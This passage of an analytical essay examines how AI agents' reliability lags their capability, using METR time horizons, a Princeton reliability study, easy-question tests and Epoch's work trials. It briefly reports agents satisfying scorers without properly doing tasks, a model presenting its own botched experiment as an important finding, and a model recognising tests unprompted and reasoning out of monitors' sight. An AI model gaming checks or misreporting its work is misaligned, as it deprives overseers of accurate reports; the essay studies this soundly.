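where p is the success rate, t the length of the task, and β the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the success rate is one half, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. Solving for t gives the horizon at any other success rate:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

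For 80 percent, the term in the first brackets is 1/4. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that GPT-5 had a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes. Their ratio is 5.5, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.8.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people, not how long the agent works on it. When agents complete a task, they are usually several times faster than people. The human testers start each task without prior context, so METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new contractor, not for an employee who already knows the code.

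Nguyen and Fithian give GPT-4, released in 2023, a horizon of 4 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is so wide because few tasks are long enough to test such a model. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had raised the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, but within weeks METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even the larger suite as nearly saturated.

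METR added much longer tasks in November 2026, when it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. METR earlier estimated the doubling time for models released after 2023 at 129 days, or 4.2 months. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the confidence interval for that estimate as 104 to 158 days.

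### From horizons to months

Consider all tasks that take a person two hours. At some date the best agent's 50 percent horizon reaches two hours. The delay is the further wait until the best agent's 80 percent horizon, or its 99 percent horizon, also reaches two hours. If horizons at every success rate double equally fast, then

delay = doubling time × log₂(50 percent horizon / horizon at p)

Suppose the doubling time is 4.3 months and the 50 percent horizon is ten times the 80 percent one. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, so the delay to 80 percent is about 14 months. By METR's formula, the 50 percent horizon is then about 2,060 times the 99 percent one, so the delay to 99 percent is 11 doublings, or 47 months.

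The result is easier to follow in terms of odds. METR's curve can also take the form

p / (1 − p) = (h/t)^β

where the left side is the odds of success. For tasks of a fixed length, the odds grow as h grows, and they double every 4.3/β months. That is 7.1 months if the ratio between the two horizons is ten, and 5.0 months if it is five. Going from 50 percent (odds of 1 to 1) to 80 percent (4 to 1) always takes two doublings of the odds, and going to 99 percent (99 to 1) takes 6.6.

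| Success rate | Odds | Delay after 50 percent, ratio of five | Delay after 50 percent, ratio of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 10 months | 14 months |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 16 months | 23 months |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 33 months | 47 months |
| 99.9% | 999 to 1 | 50 months | 71 months |

Raising the success rate from 99 to 99.9 percent, which makes failures ten times rarer, adds 17 months at the lower ratio and 24 at the higher one. The newer doubling time of 3.6 months shortens every delay by about a sixth, so the 33-month delay becomes 28 months.

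This calculation measures the delay from 50 percent success, which comes later than a first demonstration. An agent that succeeds one time in ten will probably succeed at least once in ten attempts, and a company can show that success to the public. On the same curve, 50 percent is still 16 to 23 months away, so the whole delay from such a demonstration to 99 percent would be four to six years.

### A ratio of five or ten

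The choice of ratio changes the wait for 99 percent reliability by more than a year. The ratio was 5.5 for GPT-5 and about ten for Claude Opus 4.6, whose two horizons were 12 hours and roughly 1 hour 10 minutes. Taken literally, these figures mean that dependable use fell further behind occasional success in the six months between the two models.

Much of that change probably comes from how METR fits the curve, a problem METR explained in a March 2026 note. The curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but agents occasionally fail them. A failure where the curve predicted 99.9 percent success counts heavily against the fit, so the fitted curve comes out flatter. This raises the 50 percent horizon and lowers the 80 percent one.

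METR showed how large the effect was by changing all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones, the 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80 percent horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

Errors in the task lengths also flatten the curve. METR estimates that 80 percent of individual human times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length. The note tries to correct for this by adding more noise to the lengths, measuring the effect on the horizons, and extrapolating back to zero noise.

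Another remedy is to assume that all models have the same slope. The shared-slope curve predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than any other curve METR tried. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed its advantage over METR's standard curve on 11 of 12 measures. If a shared slope predicts better than separate slopes, much of the apparent difference between models' ratios is likely to be noise.

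| Estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Delay to 80% | Delay to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's standard curve | 12 h | about 1 h 10 min | 10 | 14 months | 47 months |
| All tasks under 15 minutes changed to successes | 9 h | just over 2 h | about 4.2 | 9 months | 30 months |
| Standard curve, corrected for errors in task length | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min | 6.0 | 11 months | 37 months |
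| One slope for all models | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min | 5.2 | 10 months | 34 months |

Each adjustment brings the ratio down to between four and six. Newer models seem to fit the same range. Metavert reports horizons of at least 16 hours at 50 percent and 3 to 4 hours at 80 percent, a ratio of four or more. The evidence therefore supports a ratio of five better than one of ten.

Errors that stretch all the horizons by the same factor matter less, because they shift the dates for 50 percent and 80 percent success equally and don't change the delay between them. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would shift both dates by about five months. No variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10 percent. However, METR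 may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias that would change the doubling time and that this analysis couldn't test.

Later results provide a rough check on the ten-month estimate. GPT-5 reached 50 percent success on tasks of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, so a ten-month delay would mean 80 percent success on such tasks by about June 2026. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest 50 percent horizon, but its 80 percent horizon was still 1 hour 10 minutes. By October, Metavert was reporting 3 to 4 hours. The real delay was therefore probably between 6 and 14 months. This is consistent with the estimate but is a weak test of it, especially as METR changed its set of tasks in between.

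### Why the figure for 99 percent is so weak

METR does not publish a 99 percent horizon. It expects one to follow a similar trend, because the 50 and 80 percent horizons have followed similar trends, but measuring it would take many more very short tasks. An agent would need about 300 successes in a row to show with 95 percent confidence that its success rate was at least 99 percent. METR has only 228 tasks, which range from a few seconds' work to more than 20 hours'.

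The scoring would also have to be nearly perfect. If two tasks in a hundred are broken and impossible to pass, even a flawless agent scores 98 percent. Scoring software can also mark failures as successes. According to Metavert, reviewers rejected at least 16 percent of the runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours, because the agent had satisfied the scorer without properly doing the task.

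Without measurements near 99 percent, the estimated delay depends on the shape of the curve. The March note tried several, including the Weibull curve used in survival statistics, in which the chance of failure rises with the length of the task. The Weibull curve predicted held-out results about as well as METR's standard curve. If both pass through the same 50 and 80 percent points, with task lengths that differ by a factor of five, the delay to 99 percent is 37 months with the Weibull curve and 33 with the standard one.

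METR also tried a Cauchy curve, which allows for many more failures on easy tasks. Through the same two points, it gives a delay of 19 years to 99 percent. It wasn't among the best predictors, so 19 years isn't a serious forecast. But a ten-month delay to 80 percent is compatible with very different delays to 99 percent, depending on how often agents fail easy tasks. If they keep failing one easy task in fifty for reasons unrelated to its length, they will never reach 99 percent, however long their 50 percent horizons grow.

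The standard curve also treats every doubling of task length as an equal step in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Among tasks of several hours, success must then fall more steeply with length than it does on average. For those tasks, the wait for 99 percent success is probably somewhat shorter than 33 months.

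These figures are all averages over many tasks. GPT-5's results suggest that models often go from always failing a task to always completing it fairly abruptly, and that this happens at different times for different tasks. If so, most of the 33 months is the wait for the last few tasks. A company with one recurring task might find an agent dependable soon after its first success, or might still be waiting three years later. The company would learn more from running that task a few hundred times than from any time horizon.

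### Comparing agents with people

A 99 percent success rate may be the wrong standard for long tasks, because people don't meet it either. METR recorded how often its human testers succeeded as well as how long they took. A curve fitted to their results has a 50 percent horizon of 98 minutes, shorter than GPT-5's 137, and a success rate of about 22 percent on 16-hour tasks. But the testers' success rate fell more slowly with task length than GPT-5's did, and the two fitted curves cross at about four and a half hours. GPT-5 was more reliable on shorter tasks and less reliable on longer ones.

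The crossing point is a human-relative horizon. If the logarithm of the odds is a − b log₂ t for both the agent and the testers, the curves cross where

log₂ t = (a for the agent − a for the testers) / (b for the agent − b for the testers)

For models up to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, of November 2025, this horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50 percent horizon doubled every seven months. This horizon grows faster because its denominator approaches zero as an agent's slope approaches the testers'. The horizon then goes to infinity, even though the agent still fails often. Supporters of the measure argue that fixed success rates therefore understate how fast agents are catching up with people. They expected agents to overtake METR's testers at every task length during 2026.

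Claude Opus 4.5, released the same month, had a slope of 0.40, compared with the testers' 0.39, which put its human-relative horizon at 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years. Supporters warned against taking the number literally. Critics replied that the model's curve was flat partly because it did badly on some tasks well within its range. The March note describes the same problem in METR's own horizons. The problem is worse for human-relative horizons, because an agent can get a longer one by failing more easy tasks.

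The human testers are also a doubtful standard, because METR gave them only weak incentives to succeed. If they had completed half of the 16-hour tasks instead of 22 percent, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon would have been 36 minutes. Supporters answer that AI would still overtake stronger human testers, with a delay only until about the end of 2026. The two sides also disagree about whether slopes are getting flatter. The slopes vary a lot from model to model, and the trend is barely significant even among OpenAI's models alone.

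The comparison with people is sensible for an employer choosing between an agent and a contractor, but its growth rate is too sensitive to small changes in slope to be used for estimating dates.

### What the calculation can date

The calculation gives a rough date for 80 percent success on tasks like METR's, which are self-contained, clearly specified and scored by software. It can't give a reliable date for 99 percent, and it applies poorly to most paid work. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when METR judged the whole work instead of relying on automatic tests.

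Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. With a doubling time of 4.3 months, these ratios add 22 or 23 months to the delay. The delay would be longer if horizons for real work grew more slowly than METR's, and Naam finds that OpenAI's grew much more slowly between June and October 2026. Some of the gap may be an artifact of Naam's method, which estimated the METR horizons from a general index of AI capability.

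The delay can't be calculated for some work because models have not yet succeeded at it, which leaves no starting date and no odds of success to double. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The doubling time may not hold for three years either. In January 2026 Cotra used the trend to forecast the longest 50 percent horizon at the end of the year, with a median of 24 hours and a one in five chance of more than about 40. If a working week is 40 hours, GPT-6 Astra had reached that upper figure by November. Progress may also be speeding up as AI does more of the research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress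 at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If horizons everywhere doubled in half the 4.3 months assumed here, the delay would shrink from 33 months to about 17.

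## Whether AI reliability has followed capability, 2024 to 2026

Estimates of delays based on METR's time horizons assume that as agents manage longer tasks, their success rate on shorter ones keeps rising toward 100 percent. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University tested something close to this by giving agents the same tasks repeatedly. They concluded in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) that two years of rapid gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

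Their conclusion seems right for the models they tested, but it is narrower than it first appears because their reliability score largely leaves out how often an agent succeeds. The strongest models released since then also look much more consistent, at least on short questions.

### What the Princeton researchers measured

Engineers in industries such as aviation and nuclear power measure several aspects of reliability separately. The researchers followed this practice and chose four aspects, including consistency and robustness. Consistency is whether an agent's results, actions and costs stay the same each time it attempts the same task. Robustness is whether its performance holds up when a tool fails or someone rewords the request. The researchers scored robustness by dividing accuracy under the changed conditions by normal accuracy, so a fall from 80 to 72 percent gives a score of 0.9.

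Predictability is whether users can judge from an agent's stated confidence when to trust it. Safety, in the paper's narrow sense, is how often the agent breaks rules during a task and how much harm that does.

The study covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. In τ-bench, they acted as an airline's customer service agent, changing bookings and issuing refunds for simulated customers. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton group used only the remaining 26.

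Each agent attempted every task five times with identical wording. The researchers also tried five rewordings of each task, made tools fail with a probability of 20 percent, and changed details such as date formats and data field names. Afterwards they asked the agent how confident it was, and an AI model checked the record for broken rules.

The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers kept safety separate because an average can hide a rare disaster. An agent that caused the worst category of harm in one task out of 100 would still score 0.99 on their safety formula.

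### An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent

The formula for consistency of results is

C = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of the five attempts at a task that succeeded. A task contributes 1 if the agent succeeded five times or not at all, 0.36 if it succeeded four times or once, and 0.04 if it succeeded three times or twice.

Of the two earlier agents that both scored 60 percent, the one that always solves the same 60 tasks has a consistency of 1. The other, which has a 60 percent chance of solving each task, has a true consistency of 0.04. With only five attempts per task, however, it would score about 0.23 on average, because some tasks would by chance have the same result on four or all five attempts.

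The formula scores a task the agent always fails the same as one it always solves. The researchers did this to make the measure independent of capability, but it makes the trend over time easy to misread. Suppose an older agent always solves 20 tasks out of 100, always fails 50, and solves each of the other 30 three times in five. A newer agent always solves 70 and solves each of the other 30 three times in five. Both have a consistency of 0.71, even though the number of tasks a user can depend on has risen from 20 to 70.

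A rise in capability can even lower the consistency score. If an agent goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time, its consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggested that larger models vary more between attempts because they have more ways to solve a problem. Some of the smaller models' consistency may come from tasks they never solve.

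### Which parts improved

Overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The researchers suggest that consistent behavior is easier on τ-bench because its customer service tasks are more structured, but they don't rule out other causes.

All the models' results remained inconsistent from one attempt to the next. Agents chose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order, and the amount of computing they used varied widely, especially on GAIA. This makes both the cost of running an agent and its results hard to predict.

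Most models handled broken tools and changed formats well. They varied much more in how well they handled reworded requests, and the newest models had improved only modestly. This is odd, because a failed database query seems a more serious obstacle than a customer writing "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription."

Predictability improved in one respect. Recent models, particularly Anthropic's Claude models, were much better calibrated than early ones, meaning that their stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate. But an agent that succeeds on 70 percent of tasks could report 70 percent confidence every time and be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone find its mistakes. For that, it has to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Recent models had generally become better at this on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest had become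 worse.

Recent models also broke fewer rules in the customer service tasks. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, and serious violations were rare.

The overall gain is small partly because of how the researchers built the score. Consistency of results makes up only a ninth of it. Another two-ninths measure how well models cope with broken tools and changed formats, where most models were already near the maximum.

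The comparison between old and new models may also be uneven. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero where they could. They couldn't do this for reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, so those ran at their default settings. Some newer models therefore kept a source of randomness that the zero setting removed from older ones, which could hide some of the improvement in reliability. Even so, the reasoning models were generally more reliable than the others.

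Rabanser and colleagues also list as limitations their use of only two benchmarks, one set of supporting software for each, and an AI model to judge safety. The τ-bench sample has only 26 tasks, so an agent that solves one of them three times instead of five loses almost 0.04 in consistency.

### Does enough capability make reliability redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues argue in an appendix that reliability needs to be measured separately from capability, because a more capable model is certain to be reliable only if its accuracy is perfect. Current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and will probably stay that way because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks. Two models with the same accuracy can also be very different to work with. If a model always fails the same tasks, its users can learn to avoid them, which is harder when the failures are unpredictable.

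The reply is strongest for middling success rates. The lowest possible consistency for an average success rate a is (2a − 1)², which occurs when the agent is equally likely to succeed at every task.

| Average success rate | Lowest possible consistency |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.04 |
| 80% | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.64 |
| 95% | 0.81 |
| 99% | 0.96 |

A system with 60 percent average accuracy could be very consistent or very inconsistent, but one with 99 percent must be consistent on nearly all tasks, so the objection becomes largely correct well before accuracy is perfect. The point about harder benchmarks is also less relevant to users than to researchers, because the refunds a company wants an agent to process don't get harder as AI improves.

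But a high average is reassuring only for the tasks and wording used to measure it. The agent's success rate may drop when a customer phrases the same request differently, so the Princeton group tested reworded requests.

### Sixteen answers to easy questions

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested much newer models on both repeated and varied questions. They collected 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that require the same skill. Each model answered every question six times, without tools.

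The researchers estimated how often a model would answer a question correctly on all four attempts (pass^4), and how often it would do so for all four questions in a family, which requires 16 correct answers.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right four times out of four | Right on all 16 answers in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
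| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 80.7% | 49.7% |

The five best models averaged 97 percent on single tries and 86 percent on whole families of four questions. Most of the drop comes from asking more questions rather than from inconsistent answers to the same question. Requiring four correct answers to the same question lowered the average only from 97 to 95.5 percent. A model with a 95.5 percent chance of passing each of four separate questions would pass all four 83 percent of the time, close to the actual 86. If the mistakes had fallen at random among all the answers, only about 60 percent of families would have had all 16 answers correct.

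GPT-6.2 Astra was hardly erratic. It got 97.9 percent of questions right at least once in four tries and 97.5 percent right every time, so it almost always failed about a dozen of the 544 questions and answered nearly all the others correctly every time. Rabanser and colleagues consider this kind of unreliability manageable, provided users can tell which questions the model will fail. This may be hard, because a model that fails one question in a family usually answers the other three correctly. In one family, 15 of the 18 models tested failed the same variant.

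When GPT-6.2 Astra ran with less reasoning, it still got 97.9 percent of questions right at least once in four tries, but only 90.7 percent right every time. Extra reasoning therefore made it more dependable on questions it could already answer, but did not enable it to answer new ones. Extra reasoning helped less with pictures. It raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score on whole families from 55 to 97.5 percent in mathematics and symbol manipulation, but only from 67 to 70 percent in vision. Visual mistakes, such as miscounting objects or misjudging their positions, made up 73 percent of all wrong answers.

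These percentages don't describe everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only easy questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had got wrong. They also kept only families whose original question was solved by at least three of four people. Even after that selection, the average person, working without a calculator, got 90.8 percent of the originals right. Nobody tested people on the variants or asked them the same question repeatedly, so the results don't show that the best models are less reliable than people. They do show that people and models make different mistakes, since people did worst on mathematics and language and best on pictures, while models did the opposite.

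Ranking all 18 models by single-try accuracy gives almost the same order as ranking them by their scores on whole families, with only two pairs of neighbors changing places. For these models and questions, single-try accuracy was nearly enough to tell which model was more consistent, but not how much more. GPT-6.2 Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by 4.4 points on single tries and by almost 19 points on whole families.

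### Work that an employer would accept

Benchmarks with short, definite answers leave out most of what makes paid work difficult. The research group Epoch AI therefore gave six models 11 tasks based on its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Its staff judged the results by the standards they apply to each other's work. In the first round, the two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

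Epoch would have rejected or sent back every result, so a score of 65 percent doesn't mean that 65 percent of the work was usable. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models and set their word limits so low that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. This could easily have misled a manager who read only the conclusion.

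The November round included two newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that still no model met the employee standard, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

The finding that no model passed any task slightly understates what AI can do, because Epoch had already removed one task from the test. Claude Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable basic chart on the first try most of the time, so the staff dropped that task and partly automated it. If researchers remove each task once models can do it, the remaining tasks will always make AI look incapable.

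Whether these results concern reliability is also debatable, because no model has met Epoch's standard on these tasks even once. As with the AI evaluations that METR asked models to design, there is no first success from which to measure a delay.

AI agents have become more successful at freelance work. The Remote Labor Index measures the share of real freelance projects that agents complete to a standard a paying client would accept, as judged by human evaluators who compare each result with a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent completed 2.5 percent of projects to this standard when the benchmark came out, and that Claude Fable 5 later completed 15.8 percent. That is a sixfold rise, but Claude Fable 5 still failed on about five out of six projects.

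### From under 1 percent to 100 percent

The fastest rise in scores in 2026 was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions. Players have to discover the rules and the goal by experimenting, and their score depends on whether they finish and how few actions they take. People can solve all the games. When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, the best of the leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 percent, according to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026).

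By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on one adapted to OpenAI's models. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these figures from ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), he reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard setup.

In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write, while the adapted one preserves its hidden reasoning from turn to turn and condenses long conversations. The difference first attracted attention in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent on the official test, according to The Decoder. OpenAI found the low score puzzling for a model that had solved open problems in mathematics. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026)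 attributes the improvement to retaining the reasoning and condensing the conversation. ARC Prize defended its setup as the fair way to compare models from different companies, and now publishes results for both setups.

On the standard setup, these scores mainly show a higher average rather than dependability, since a score of 70 percent doesn't measure how much the model's results on each game vary from attempt to attempt.

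A score near 100 percent leaves little room for inconsistency, and some evidence suggests it wasn't luck. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores for GPT-6 Astra, the September predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, at six levels of reasoning effort. On the adapted setup, they ranged from 96.7 to 99.9 percent. Six high scores are better evidence of dependability than one, although they aren't exact repetitions because the effort changed. At maximum effort, the model also used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels.

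On the standard setup, the same model scored between 17.5 and 62.7 percent. Its dependability therefore came from the model and its memory system together, much as Wanlass's n-channel transistors switched off properly only with an extra voltage on the body. The higher scores still count, because a company using the model can choose the better setup, but any claim of dependability has to specify the setup. ARC Prize also points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

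### Does the Princeton finding hold for newer models?

The Princeton sample ends just before this jump. Its newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.43 and 0.18 percent on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The study is good evidence that inconsistency persisted through two years of progress, but weak evidence about the much more capable models that followed.

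On short questions, at least, GPT-6.2 Astra has nearly eliminated the variation between attempts that Rabanser and colleagues found in every model. The share of question families answered inconsistently also fell quickly, from 17 percent with GPT-6 Astra to 8 percent with GPT-6.2 Astra. Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about using AI, argues in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that the unevenness of the latest models is no longer about simple errors. That is one experienced user's impression, and Claude Fable 5.2 got about one in 15 of Google's easy questions wrong. But those questions were chosen to expose models' errors, so the result doesn't necessarily contradict him.

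Agents are a harder test because small error rates add up over many steps. An agent that makes an irreversible mistake on one step in 50 will finish only two-thirds of its 20-step jobs. The best sign that newer models can sustain a long series of decisions comes from Slay the Spire, a strategy game in which the cards and opponents change every run. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning more than 90 percent of runs at the basic difficulty. This win rate measures repeated success under varying conditions, unlike a single benchmark score. However, a game has fixed rules and a clear result, and losing does no harm.

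There is much less evidence on whether newer models are less confident when they are wrong. Kelly and colleagues found that Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39 percent of the failures they examined, compared with 14 percent for Google's and 7 percent for OpenAI's. The researchers didn't check how often the models hedged when they were right, so Anthropic's models may just hedge more often overall. Repeating the Princeton tests on GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 would help to answer the question, preferably with many more than 26 customer service tasks. If those models solve nearly every task, the tests would also need harder ones to produce enough failures to check the models' confidence against.

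## Where AI differs from a transistor process

The ten-year delay in n-channel transistors is a useful guide to AI only to the extent that the two technologies face similar obstacles. The table compares them on six points. Its last column is a judgment of each effect's direction, because nobody has measured these effects separately.

| Point | Likeness | Difference | Effect on AI's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
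| Cause of failures | Both can pass a test and then fail in use | Drift had one main cause, while AI errors have many | Longer |
| Copying | A laboratory success has to work elsewhere | Model weights copy exactly, but prompts, tools and users vary | Shorter for the supplier, less so for the user |
| Stability | Test results apply only to the version tested | Developers replace models within months | Longer where failures take months to appear |
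| Checking | People can discard bad results | Checking a computer-readable proof is very cheap, but checking advice may cost as much as giving it | Much shorter where a cheap check exists |
| Early use | Both found uses that tolerate faults | A person can correct an AI model's work before using it | Very short for supervised use, unclear for unsupervised use |
| Pace | Computers sped up research in both fields | AI can do research on AI | Shorter, by an amount that depends on testing |

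### Many causes and no quick diagnosis

Sodium caused most of the drift in early MOS transistors, and capacitance-voltage testing showed within minutes whether a change in the process had helped. AI errors have no single main cause. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, sort them into four levels: the model or its data can be wrong, an agent can skip a check or keep retrying, an agent can take an action nobody authorized, or the fault can lie in how several agents, or the people overseeing them, work together.

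In one example, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. No single part has obviously failed, so a better model might not prevent the mistake.

AI differs from transistors here only in degree, since n-channel devices also had more than one problem. Fixed oxide charge remained after manufacturers had controlled the sodium. But engineers could measure both kinds of charge directly. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a way to read what happens inside a model, which is the aim of interpretability research.

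*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool. A copy of the model turns the numbers that represent its internal activity into a written description, and a second copy tries to recover the numbers from the description. Training rewards the pair for accurate recovery. Researchers used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model had apparently recognized a test without mentioning it. The training doesn't guarantee that the descriptions are true, so the researchers confirmed their findings by other methods.

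These tools are still a long way from a capacitance test. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has shifted from trying to explain models completely, which has proved difficult, to safety work that could pay off within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic already uses some of the tools to monitor its models, but they aren't reliable enough to be the main defense. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Meanwhile, the need for such tools is growing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read the written reasoning may catch fewer problems.

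Some researchers are more hopeful. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that people can now understand most of the individual neurons (a model's small computing units), even in very large models. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarizes two sceptical replies. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the argument was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of how a leading model works. Cammarata and Hilton could both be right, because knowing what each neuron responds to doesn't explain how millions of them together produce a particular mistake.

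Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that neurons rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once, but that making a model get a single fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Removing something from a model is therefore harder than removing sodium from a furnace. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they tested methods for making models "unlearn" hazardous knowledge, and most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Phosphorus glass similarly trapped sodium instead of removing it, and chipmakers could accept that because they knew what voltages and temperatures their chips would face. An AI company can't be as sure what its model will face, since some users will deliberately look for the hidden knowledge.

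Engineers can fix a problem without fully understanding its cause. Manufacturers used phosphorus glass without knowing exactly why it worked, and AI developers reduce many kinds of error at once by training better models and letting them reason for longer. But developers who don't know what causes the errors can't easily tell which ones remain. AI failures are therefore more likely to decline gradually than to drop suddenly the way drift did when Snow changed how he made gates.

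### Exact copies and different users

Fairchild's factory struggled to reproduce the transistors its laboratory had made. AI companies don't directly face this problem, because a trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that can be copied exactly. IBM took four years to turn its laboratory process into a product, so exact copying could remove a substantial part of the delay.

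Identical weights don't guarantee identical results. A model's output often varies between attempts, and every company adds its own instructions, tools and data. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that made the same AI coding tools available to everyone. After adopting AI, developers produced about 44 percent more code changes in projects started since 2022. In older projects the increase was 12 percent, too small to distinguish from chance. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output within nine months and the lightest users gained nothing, although productive developers may simply have used AI more. Much of the variation that a chipmaker would find in its factory therefore appears when customers use the model.

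Copying also reproduces a model's faults. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents that ran on the same model tended to fail together. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on one job in ten, and a second agent that checks its work misses one mistake in ten. If the two agents fail independently, one job in 100 goes wrong unnoticed. If the second agent is a copy that always misses the first one's mistakes, one job in ten goes wrong unnoticed. A company that has one copy of a model check another may get much less protection than it expects.

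### Test results that expire

Shankar's longest tests of p-channel transistors took about twenty months. Such long tests make sense only if the manufacturer will keep using much the same process. AI users can seldom count on that. Between September 2025 and February 2026, Anthropic released three major models, and the company that He and colleagues studied retired one of its two coding tools. A twenty-month test of the first of those models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, started at its release, would finish in May 2027.

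Pan and colleagues write that evidence of reliability expires when the model, its data or its tools change. Retesting is easy if the task is short and software can score it. Demonstrating 99 percent reliability takes about 300 successes in a row, and demonstrating 99.9 percent takes about 3,000, but thousands of copies of the system can make those attempts at the same time. Running more copies doesn't help find failures sooner if they appear only after months of use, such as those of an agent that relies on its own increasingly outdated notes.

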